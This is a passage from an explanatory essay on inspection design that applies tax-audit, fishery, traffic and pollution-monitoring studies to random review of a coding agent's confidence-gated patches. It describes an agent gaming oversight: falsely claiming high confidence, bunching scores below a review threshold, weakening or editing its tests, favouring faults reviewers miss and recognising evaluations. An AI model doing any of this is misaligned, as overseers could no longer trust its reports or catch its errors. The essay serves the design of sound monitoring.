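Models that learn by small steps may never reach this point, because each one's improvement changes what is best for the other. The paper therefore lets the rewards change during training. After each round, a controller measures how well the two models are doing by the developers' own standards and chooses the next set of rewards from a list of eight. It favours sets that have done well recently but keeps trying the others.

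The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The developers' standard gave 1 point for a correct program without a false alarm, 0.5 for an error that the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. Training ran for 80 rounds on about 3,600 programming problems.

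The paper counts every wrong program that the solver submits as a hallucination, even if the auditor catches it. With changing rewards, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples on 200 held-out problems. They ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone. The solver had learned to abstain, mostly on problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it would have skipped, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all problems.

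The improvement only partly carried over to LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The hallucination rate was 0.57, compared with 0.84 for the simpler of the two fixed reward sets. But by the developers' own standard, the trained pair did worse than the original model because it abstained much more often. The scoring helps explain this, because a wrong program that the auditor catches earns 0.5, five times as much as an honest abstention.

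Each variant had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered, because it used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times and its final estimates of their value were nearly identical. A comparison with rewards that changed at random would show whether choosing the rewards helped or whether varying them was enough.

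One of the fixed reward sets failed in a way that resembles the inspection game. Midway through training, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that auditing stopped being worthwhile as the solver improved. Yet about 60% of that solver's held-out samples were still wrong at the end of training, which should have made auditing very worthwhile. Another possible cause is that the auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for staying silent about a wrong program. An auditor that is bad at writing tests would learn to stay silent under those rewards, however many errors there were. Agarwal and colleagues also propose hidden random review of unflagged answers, which would let developers penalise that silence.

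### When both sides want the same thing

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) removes the conflict between the human and the AI instead of managing it. In the game, the AI chooses between acting on its own and asking, while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can replace or stop the AI's proposed action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Under the other three combinations of choices, the action goes ahead, so safety depends on the AI being willing to ask.

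Their main theorem gives conditions under which the AI's incentive to act autonomously is harmless. The game must be a potential game, which means that a single number, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The human's payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's strategy. The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the AI acts instead of asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

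If the AI gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the potential must rise by the same amount. The human's payoff changes by that rise plus the change in the remainder. The remainder doesn't fall, so the human can't lose.

The inspection game has no potential function. The players gain 1, 19, 9 and 1 as they move around its cycle, so the potential would have to be 30 higher when they return to the cell where they started, which is impossible. The simplest way to meet the theorem's conditions is to give both players the same reward, for example one that penalises questions, oversight and unsafe actions. The theorem is then almost trivial, since anything that benefits the AI benefits the human equally. It is most useful as a design target for oversight systems, which shouldn't give the AI a private reason to avoid oversight.

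Small departures from that target can matter. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by acting alone, where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so a private reward of 0.01 per step, such as a bonus for passing a confidence gate, would allow a loss of up to 4.

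Overman and Bayati tested the shared reward in a small grid world where a fixed policy walked through lava that was absent during its training. Over 2,500 rounds of learning, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, even though the simulated human could only pick a safe move at random. In a second test, on office-style tasks with software tools, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model learned to ask and to oversee mainly at risky steps. One copy played the human, so the test doesn't show how real supervisors would behave.

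Shared interests may also not be enough when each side knows something the other doesn't. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot and a supervisor who want the same outcome. The robot detects a broken shelf bracket that the supervisor can't see, and the supervisor puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Picking the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, which averages 49, so the supervisor would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and would change nothing, so the robot picks the item without asking, and the stack falls. The failure disappears if the supervisor understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A low confidence score likewise helps only if reviewers treat it as a reason to look harder.

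### How a trained policy differs from a rational violator

Training can favour violations that raise a model's expected reward even if the model never reasons about rewards. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in this sense. With the payoffs above, the break-even inspection rate should again be 10%.

Unlike a rational violator, a policy that can't infer the new inspection rate changes only through further training. A company that cut its audits after training might see no increase in false claims for months and conclude that it had never needed them. The next round of training could then reinforce the violations that the audits had kept down.

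The size of a penalty may also matter less in training than the game implies. A rational violator cares only about the average, so a penalty of 19 imposed half as often deters about as well as one of 9. But the normalisation in GRPO, which hid large penalties in He and colleagues' work, can also weaken rare ones. Suppose four of a group's eight attempts at a task are violations, and the company inspects 11% of all attempts. In 63% of such groups, inspectors catch no violations, so each violation gets an adjustment of +1, for a total of +4. If they catch one, the penalty also inflates the standard deviation, and the four adjustments add up to only about −1.

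Averaged over all possible outcomes, the total is about +2.1. Training would therefore make violations more common, although they lose 0.1 on average. The inspection rate would have to reach about 28% to reverse this in groups with four violators. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because at an 11% inspection rate the total stays positive however large the penalty is. Without the division by the standard deviation, the break-even rate returns to 10%. A company that takes its audit rate from the inspection game also has to check what its training algorithm does to rare, large penalties.

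## What have tax authorities learned from choosing audits by rule?

In the inspection games, both sides know what a violation and an inspection are worth. Tax authorities don't know this, and they have to choose which returns to audit from millions filed by people who may respond to how the authorities choose. Several field and natural experiments have measured that response.

### How the IRS scores a tax return

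The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) computes a score for every individual income tax return, according to *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023), a chapter of its staff manual. The score is called DIF, short for discriminant function, and a higher one generally means that an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. Each year, headquarters sets a cutoff score for each class of return. Returns above the cutoff go to classification, a further screening to identify which ones merit an audit and what the examiner should look at.

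A confidence gate works similarly, except that a low score triggers the review. The IRS sets its cutoff largely by how many returns its examiners need, whereas the formula 1 − R/E sets a threshold from costs. The IRS also computes the score itself instead of asking taxpayers how sure they are. But the score depends on figures that taxpayers enter, so anyone who knew the scoring formula could adjust a draft return until it scored below the cutoff. The IRS keeps the scoring formula and the scores confidential, and US law lets it withhold its selection standards when disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

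Some of the IRS's rules for choosing audits are public. Corporations with assets of $10 million or more get no DIF score, and their returns go to classification automatically.

### Random audits to fit the formula

The IRS fits the DIF formula on data from its National Research Program, which audits randomly selected returns to measure how well taxpayers comply. A formula fitted only on ordinary audits would have the selective labels problem, because its data would come mainly from the kinds of return that earlier formulas had selected. According to an IRS paper on a related score for unreported income, the agency first developed its formulas from research audits of returns for 1974.

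*Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, explains how the IRS draws the sample. The IRS traditionally sorted returns into groups by features such as reported income and self-employment, then chose at random within each group. The sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 12,800 for 2006, when the IRS began basing each estimate on three years of data. The IRS attributed a second drop, from 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, to declining resources. The 2021 sample had 4,000 returns.

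That sample had two parts, both chosen with the help of machine learning. The IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of misreporting and chose 1,500 at random from those groups, with every return having some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because its models predicted a large change in tax. A company could divide its reviews of high-scoring patches in the same way, but only the random part would show how common errors are among all high-scoring patches.

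The research audits also show that a favourable report can be very unreliable. In an average year, about 1.9 million taxpayers reported losses or no income. GAO estimates that 37% of them belonged in a higher income bracket, and some in a much higher one.

Even these audits miss a lot. To estimate how much, the IRS compares examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, then works out what the best examiner would have found on every return. This adjustment raised its estimate of the tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. The method can't reveal anything that every examiner misses, and it will overstate the total if some examiners find errors that aren't there. IRS officials told GAO that the estimate is hard to check because the agency can't audit the same taxpayer twice. The software company, however, can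 give the same patch to two engineers and see how often one finds an error that the other missed.

The IRS and its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), have also disagreed about whether to use the results of ordinary audits to improve the formula. TIGTA favored doing so in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019). The IRS replied that its research data already supported the formula and that the audit results in question contained nothing it could act on. Ordinary audits are far more numerous than research audits, and they can show that a feature the formula flags as suspicious rarely leads to a correction. But they are little help in finding errors on the kinds of return that the formula never selects.

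### Selection in 2025 and 2026

The IRS still used DIF in May 2025, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), but a machine-learning model had taken over the classification of individual returns from people. The model learns how the lines of a return usually relate to one another and recommends three issues to the examiner, who can add or drop some. Because it learns from current returns and not from the results of past audits, it can identify unusual returns but can't determine whether they are wrong.

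The IRS also tested a model for choosing which individual returns to audit. The pilot suggested that it would bring in more tax per hour of examination, but that more audits would end with no change to the return. Both can happen because an audit with a 40% chance of recovering $5,000 is worth $2,000 on average, while one with an 80% chance of recovering $1,000 is worth $800. Similarly, the share of reviews that find an error is a poor measure of a confidence gate if some errors are much more serious than others. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy this model, and TIGTA found that the agency had no adequate process for checking whether the models already in use outperformed the methods they replaced.

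TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets more than doubled between 2011 and 2023, to 334,686, while the share audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. The IRS used an AI-assisted process to help choose 82 of the largest for audit. Most of those audits were unfinished in December 2025, so nobody yet knows how good the selections were. Among partnerships of all sizes, 47% of audits of 2021 returns led to no change. With so few audits, poor selection or the difficulty of tracing income through layers of partners is a more likely explanation than successful deterrence.

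The IRS also failed to follow through on a threat. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 partnerships about discrepancies in their balance sheets and warned that an inadequate reply could lead to an audit. It got no reply from 163 of them and rejected the replies of another 182. Officials then decided not to audit any of them over the letters, because they lacked the staff and the legal deadline was too close.

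The IRS's use of AI has grown while its audits have declined. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 AI projects in June 2025, including 43 for tax compliance and fraud detection. In most of these, a model produces a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides what to do. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed some of them for risk. The personal-finance site Money reports that the IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal year 2025, down from 335,000 the year before.

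IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits will mean less data for retraining the models, for instance when tax law changes. The research data are also ageing. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that projections of unpaid tax for 2022 still drew on research audits of returns for 2014 to 2016.

### Income that someone else reports

Some of the best evidence on what keeps tax returns accurate comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

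The audits let the researchers separate income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports from income that only the taxpayer reports. An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat* put the evasion rate at 0.3% for third-party-reported income and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income. By these figures, people evaded tax on about 2% of income overall, and nearly nine tenths of that evasion came from the 5% that was self-reported.

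The pattern is similar in the United States, where GAO estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income with substantial third-party reporting and 55% of income with little or none. In Italy, the undeclared share of income without third-party reporting may exceed 40%, according to Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022).

The Danish authority randomly assigned audits but not third-party reporting. People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much evasion would disappear if someone else reported their income. Still, the gap in evasion is very large and appears in several countries. Kleven and colleagues attribute the low overall evasion rate mainly to the information the authority has and less to moral reluctance to cheat, as summarised in NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010).

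For the coding agent, independent information could come from tests that the agent didn't write and can't edit, or from error logs after a patch goes into use. In the earlier example with three confidence marks, a false claim of high confidence had to face a 40% chance of exposure. Suppose automatic tests expose 30% of such claims and carry the same penalty as a review. Engineers then need to review a share a of the rest, where

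0.3 + 0.7 × a = 0.4.

This gives an audit rate of about 14%. With 40 high-confidence patches a day, the company needs about 6 reviews instead of 16.

The saving depends on how independent the information is. An employer keeps its own payroll records and has its own reasons to report wages accurately, but a second copy of the agent, judging patches from the same description, may repeat the agent's mistakes.

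### Firms just below a visible line

Spain has a special tax unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in revenue. These firms face more frequent audits and more demands for information. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that firms bunch just below the threshold. To measure bunching, researchers fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at each level of revenue, leaving out the levels near the threshold, and count how many more firms are just below it than the curve predicts.

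The data covered nearly all Spanish firms from 1999 to 2007. In an earlier version of the study, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez calculated that a firm would cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5% to avoid the stricter regime, enough to bring revenue of nearly €6.5 million down to the €6 million threshold. Reported growth also slowed markedly as firms approached the threshold. Some firms may really have stayed small, but there were also signs that firms below the threshold misreported their spending on materials and labour to evade tax.

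The Brier-score calculation predicted this pattern for a model with a bonus for passing the gate, whose scores would bunch on the side of the threshold that escapes review. The Spanish evidence shows that bunching can be large enough to detect in real data, even when participants' circumstances differ and only some of them are near the threshold.

The bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. Closer monitoring threatens a firm more when there are records to check. By the same logic, a coding agent gains most from avoiding review on the kinds of patch where engineers are good at finding errors. A smooth spread of scores around the threshold could therefore mean that the agent is honest, or that the reviews are too weak to be worth avoiding.

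A company could remove the cutoff by making the chance of review fall gradually as the score rises. The agent would then have no single score to aim for, but it would still gain from raising its score if review lowered its reward.

### Checking revenue but not costs

Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with third-party information and notified firms of the discrepancies. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that most of these firms did not respond. Those that did respond raised their declared revenue, and they matched the third-party figure when the notice included it.

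They also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm that declared $100,000 more revenue would also declare $96,000 more in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only $4,000. The authority had corrected the revenue figure, which it could check, but collected little extra tax. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since a firm that hides a sale might also hide the purchases behind it. But the almost complete offset fits the researchers' explanation that firms adjusted the figures that were harder to verify.

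A coding agent could respond in a similar way if its reward depends on several claims and the company checks only one of them. Suppose an automatic system checks the agent's claim that the tests passed. Training might then favour weaker tests, which a broken patch can also pass. The claim would be true, but the company would learn little about the patch from it.

This limits the benefit of independent information. The 14% audit rate depends on automatic tests continuing to expose 30% of false claims. If training shifts the agent's errors toward those that the tests miss, the share exposed will fall, and the audit rate will have to rise back toward 40%. Carrillo and colleagues similarly think that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to help much in low-income economies. They expect it to become more useful as it covers more transactions and governments get better at checking the rest.

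### Random and targeted audits in the laboratory

In a typical laboratory tax game, participants receive income and decide how much of it to declare. They pay tax on what they declare, and a fine if an audit finds that they declared too little. Researchers can change the audit rule while keeping everything else the same, which a tax authority can rarely do.

Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared random audits with rules that depend on what a participant declares. Their baseline was a random audit rate of 5% (noted in Cason and Gangadharan, 2006). The declaration-based rules produced far more compliance than random audits, even at a random rate of 50%. A cutoff rule, which audits people who declare too little, worked best. Rules under which a current declaration could trigger audits of past or future declarations also raised compliance significantly.

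However, the cutoff rule required many audits, and the number of audits differed between rules. The experiment shows that targeted selection can produce more compliance than random selection, but not how much of the gain came from better targeting rather than extra audits.

These results also don't support an ordinary confidence gate. The cutoff rule targeted low declared income, which taxpayers can gain from reporting falsely. For an agent that gains by passing the gate, the equivalent claim is high confidence, which an ordinary gate lets through.

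In another experiment, reported in Alm and McKee's *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, some participants learned in advance that they would be audited, and the others learned that they would not. Compliance rose in the first group and fell in the second, and it fell overall. An agent that can infer a fixed threshold likewise knows which patches will go to an engineer, so it can be careful only with those.

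### What taxpayers do after an audit

In Denmark, people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year. Kleven and colleagues take this as a sign that the audit made people think they were more likely to be caught. Letters threatening an audit also raised self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit.

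Taxpayers don't all respond to audits in the same way. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* describes an experiment in Minnesota in which randomly chosen taxpayers were told that the authorities would closely examine their returns. Those with low and middle incomes declared more than a control group, but high-income taxpayers reported lower tax liabilities. Weak contact may partly explain why US audits by mail sometimes reduced later compliance. Beer and colleagues note that 40% of recipients don't respond, and that many don't seem to regard the letters as a real audit.

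Laboratory studies have often found less compliance after an audit. One explanation is that people who have just been audited think another audit is unlikely. This is called the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a shell won't land in the same place twice. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) tested this explanation under two audit rules. When selection didn't depend on what participants declared, they lowered their estimate of the risk after an audit. When they could learn that declaring more income made an audit less likely, compliance rose after an audit. It also reports that a statistical correction for limits on what participants can declare may by itself remove the negative effect of audits on compliance.

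A tax authority can't measure these later effects from its ordinary records, because the people it selects for audit already differ from those it doesn't. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues therefore used randomly assigned audits in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (2019) to estimate how being audited changed wage earners' later deductions, and how this effect varied with their risk score. To find out whether reviews make its agent more honest, a company would need a similar comparison, for example between two copies of the same model trained with different audit rates.

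### One return a year and many rewarded attempts

Most taxpayers file once a year, rarely face an audit and never see their DIF score, so they have few chances to work out the hidden formula by trial and error. A policy in reinforcement learning may produce thousands of outputs and receive a reward for each one, so training can push its scores over a hidden threshold. The Spanish firms needed a published threshold, so their behaviour probably understates how precisely a trained policy could respond.

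A trick can also spread much faster in the company's patches than among taxpayers. A taxpayer who finds a safe way to inflate costs has to tell others before they can copy it, but the company's patches all come from a single policy. Once training reinforces a trick on one kind of bug, it may appear in every similar patch.

Taxpayers and trained models also differ in how they respond to the threat of penalties. The Danish letters changed people's returns before any new audit took place because recipients understood what an audit would mean for them. A trained model might respond to a similar warning in its instructions, but only if its earlier training had given it a reason to. The tax experiments can't show whether a model would respond this way.

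## Does unpredictable inspection work when the inspected learn?

Unlike most taxpayers, fish vendors in Chile met inspectors several times in a single month. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tracked how these vendors adapted, randomising how predictable the inspections were and measuring illegal sales without relying on the inspectors' reports.

### Fish markets in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and badly overfished species, every September while the fish breed. Most hake reaches consumers through outdoor markets. Vendors move between neighbourhoods as a group, perhaps selling at one market on Sundays and Wednesdays and at another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The study covered 106 of these rotations, called circuits, with 280 markets.

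In September 2015 the national fisheries agency sent inspectors to these markets on schedules the researchers had drawn up. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. Among the inspected circuits, 39 had a predictable schedule, such as the same days and hour each week, and 44 had visits on random days. The researchers also randomised how often inspectors came, so that 49 circuits had one visit a week and the other 34 had more, usually two. The inspectors didn't know about the study.

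Inspectors' records can't show whether inspections work, because a vendor who hides fish well looks the same in them as one who has stopped selling it. The researchers therefore sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women aged 40 to 50 like the markets' typical customers, to try to buy hake. The shoppers visited stalls about 900 times without knowing which circuits had inspections, and the researchers never told the agency which vendors had sold hake to the shoppers.

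Hake availability fell by 36 percentage points during September even in the comparison markets. The table shows the additional fall under each treatment. It counts every inspected circuit twice, once under schedule and once under frequency. The information campaign used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers to respect the ban.

| Treatment | Additional fall in availability of hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
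|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable visits | 19.2 | $4.51 |
| Predictable visits | 6.0 | $13.11 |
| One visit a week | 16.2 | $4.13 |
| More than one visit a week | 7.0 | $17.79 |
| Information campaign only | 13.1 | $4.98 |

The difference between unpredictable and predictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Extra visits don't seem to explain it either, since inspectors logged an average of about 2.7 visits to circuits with unpredictable schedules and 2.4 to the others. Keeping inspectors on call made the unpredictable schedule about 10% more expensive, but it cost far less per fish saved.

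The result for frequency is much weaker. A gap like the one between 16.2 and 7.0 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.280), so the experiment doesn't show that fewer visits work better. But circuits with about three times as many visits had no clear extra fall in sales.

The agency didn't fully follow the plan. According to its logs, 31% of the circuits assigned to be inspected never were, and 22% of those assigned no inspections had at least one. Both problems probably make inspections look less effective than they were.

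### What vendors learn from a visit

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model in which vendors learn two things from each visit: how likely inspections are and how to get through one without a fine. Suppose a vendor gains v by selling hake, expects an inspection with probability b and pays a fine F if caught. Selling openly earns

v − b × F

on average. The vendor can also hide the fish, which costs c and avoids the fine in a share g of inspections. That earns

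v − c − b × (1 − g) × F.

Each visit raises both b, which discourages selling, and g, which makes selling safer. The table uses values from the researchers' simulations, with a fine of 18, a hiding cost of 0.1 and a gain of 1 from selling.

| What the vendor has learned | Sell openly | Sell hidden fish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 5%, g = 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Sell openly |
| b = 10%, g = 0 | −0.80 | −0.90 | Stop selling |
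| b = 10%, g = 0.7 | −0.80 | 0.36 | Hide the fish |
| b = 20%, g = 0.7 | −2.60 | −0.18 | Stop selling |

A vendor who can't hide fish stops selling them when the inspection rate, b, passes 5.6%. A vendor who has learned to avoid 70% of fines doesn't stop until b passes 16.7%, so the agency has to inspect three times as often.

More frequent visits can therefore backfire for a while. In the simulations, they reduce sales faster than infrequent visits at first, do worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and do better again once vendors have nothing more to learn about hiding. A one-month ban could end while frequent visits are doing worse, but the model gives no general reason to inspect less.

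The weekly data fit this account. The two visit frequencies had similar effects early in the month, but by the end, vendors who were visited more often were selling more hake. The researchers hadn't planned these tests of learning in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of schedules.

Predictable visits also let vendors sell at a different time or place. In the second half of the month, vendors sold more on days and at markets that inspectors had skipped. For a given number of visits, each additional market that inspectors covered was associated with a further fall in sales of about 9 percentage points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agency chose markets within a circuit partly for convenience.

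### Hidden fish and "frozen" fish

Inspections reduced visible sales more than total sales. In markets that had inspections but no information campaign, the availability of fresh hake on display fell by an additional 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the fall was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. By these estimates, concealment accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent improvement.

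Some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban. Frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls with freezers were no more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

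Both tricks spread as inspections continued. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid it or claimed it was frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did. The shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

The information campaign reduced visible sales by 13.3 points and total sales by 13.1, almost the same amount. Vendors had no reason to hide fish from potential customers. The government later expanded the campaign, partly because it expected vendors to find new ways around inspections.

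Random timing offers little protection against concealment, because fish hidden in a cooler stays hidden whichever day the inspector comes. Similarly, choosing patches for review at random stops a coding agent from putting its broken patches where nobody looks, but training can still favour faults that engineers tend to miss. In the earlier example with three confidence marks, auditing 40% of high-confidence patches removed the gain from a false mark if every audit exposed it. If engineers miss half of the false marks, the audit rate has to be 80%. If they miss 70%, even reviewing every patch isn't enough, because a false mark still earns 1.0 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, twice as much as an honest low mark.

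### Drunk drivers who change roads

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan also favoured varied inspections. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) worked with 223 police stations in an area where checks for drunk driving had been extremely rare. Police chiefs ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 147 stations to hold evening checkpoints, either always at the top-ranked place or rotating randomly among all three. The other 76 stations held none.

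Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but in the detailed results, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36% with rotating checkpoints. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

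The number of drunk drivers caught would have misled the police. At fixed checkpoints it fell by about one per night over ten weeks, a large drop when the average catch was about 1.3, while at rotating checkpoints it hardly changed. A police chief who looked only at arrests might have concluded that the fixed checkpoints were deterring more drivers, just as the software company might take finding fewer errors as a sign of better patches.

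Drivers didn't simply move to the next-best road. After the campaign, police held one more checkpoint at the second-ranked place in each area. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in areas where checkpoints had rotated than in areas without a campaign, and about a third fewer where checkpoints had stayed on the first road, though the second estimate is imprecise. In the researchers' model of driver learning, people who met police on the first road suspected that the second was risky too, and when they resumed driving drunk, they mainly used the third.

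### Clean air one day in six

Many US monitoring sites measure particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air, on only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar before each year begins. Daily measurement would raise a site's annual cost from $21,000 to $41,000.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near monitors that ran one day in six. The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed.

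Local governments may have helped create the gap. Cities were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Legal penalties depend on the monitors' readings, so authorities could gain by concentrating their efforts on those days.

An unpredictable calendar would make this harder, but it wouldn't help if an authority could interfere with the measurement itself. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined a Jersey City monitor that officials were suspected of deliberately shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, the researchers found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A coding agent that can edit the tests used to judge its patches has a similar opportunity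 to interfere with measurement.

### Cars that recognised the test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Regulators could have chosen the cars and the dates at random and still recorded low emissions, because the software responded to the test itself. Measuring exhaust on ordinary roads exposed the difference.

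Zou notes that in both cases pollution falls below its normal level only while someone is measuring it. Extra monitoring days would have shown more of the pollution in US counties, but regulators would have learned nothing new about the cars from extra laboratory tests. A language model that can recognise an evaluation poses the same problem as the cars.

### When thin inspection deters nobody

Random inspection deters only if there is enough of it. Suppose drivers slow down only where the chance of a fine is at least 20%, and the police can patrol 10 of 100 equal stretches of road. Secret random patrols make the chance 10% everywhere, so nobody slows down. If the police instead announce that all 10 patrols will be somewhere on 50 named stretches, the chance there rises to 20%, and drivers slow down on half of the road. With 20 patrols, secrecy is better because the chance is 20% everywhere,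 so drivers slow down on the whole road.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies this reasoning to school exams. He argues that incentives should be concentrated when people find the desired action difficult. Students who find learning hard should therefore know exactly what the test will cover, since a small chance of a question on any topic may not be enough to make them study.

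The police can also concentrate enforcement in time. *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2003) describes a crackdown as a temporary period of heavy policing that the police announce in advance. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that crackdowns can be part of the best strategy even when the police choose their timing at random, and reports support for the theory in Belgian data on speeding. The day can be arbitrary as long as drivers know that the risk of being caught is high that day.

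The Chilean model gives the same result in the long run. The skilled vendor described above stops selling at a market only if the chance of an inspection there exceeds 16.7%. Suppose the vendor uses two markets, and the inspection probabilities for the two can total at most 25%. An even split gives each market 12.5% and deters sales at neither, while putting all the inspections at one market deters sales there. An even split becomes the better choice once the total exceeds 33.3%, and below 16.7% neither plan works. Unpredictable visits succeeded in Chile, but they therefore might not work for an agency with fewer inspectors.

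The best inspection schedule also depends on what people already believe about enforcement. Banerjee and colleagues used their model to find the best way to spread 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days. Drivers in Rajasthan initially expected crackdowns to be very short and checks on the third road to be rare. Given those beliefs, the best plan lasted 100 days and put 12 of the 20 checkpoints on the second and third roads, and the model predicted a 67% fall in drunk driving. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about crackdowns, the best plan lasted 20 days and put 90% of the checkpoints on the main road. The model then predicted a 97% fall, because a driver who met one checkpoint would correctly expect many more. The plan still needed a few checks on the other roads, or drivers would know they could avoid checkpoints there. These results are from simulations, and nobody has tested the short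 campaign on drivers with accurate beliefs.

The software company could face the same choice. Suppose it can audit only 8 of its 40 high-confidence patches a day, or 20%. If it spreads the audits evenly, each patch is audited at half the 40% rate that removes the gain from a false high mark. If 20 of the patches change the payments code and the company uses all 8 audits on those, the rate there is 40%, but a false high mark on any other patch earns the full 1.0.

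Concentrated audits can work on a model even if nobody announces them, as long as the model can distinguish payments patches from the others, because training then rewards false marks less on payments patches than on the other 20. But the company learns nothing about errors in those 20 unless it audits some of them too.

### Checks that leave nothing to recognise

Researchers could detect the adaptation in these cases because they had a measure that the people being inspected couldn't easily recognise or control. Vendors couldn't tell a mystery shopper from a customer, and selling to one never led to a fine. Drivers could avoid a checkpoint, but the accident records also covered the roads they used instead.

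Failures in ordinary use provide a similar measure for the coding agent. They come from customers' real work, so there is no test for the agent to recognise. But they can take months to appear, and some faults never produce a visible failure. The company could also have a second group of engineers examine a random sample of patches, using different methods from those in routine review. It would have to keep their verdicts out of the agent's reward, or training could start to favour faults that the second group also misses.

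Comparing the two groups' results would show how much routine review misses. In Chile, inspectors recorded illegal hake in 11% of the stalls they inspected, about a third of the rate that the mystery shoppers found. Some of that gap may be because inspectors didn't record everything or because the two groups visited at different times. If the company's routine reviews caught only a third of false high marks, it would have to improve its reviews before paying for more of them. Engineers could, for example, run each patch on inputs that the agent has never seen, much as Chile's inspectors could have started opening the coolers.

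## How much random review does a confidence gate need?

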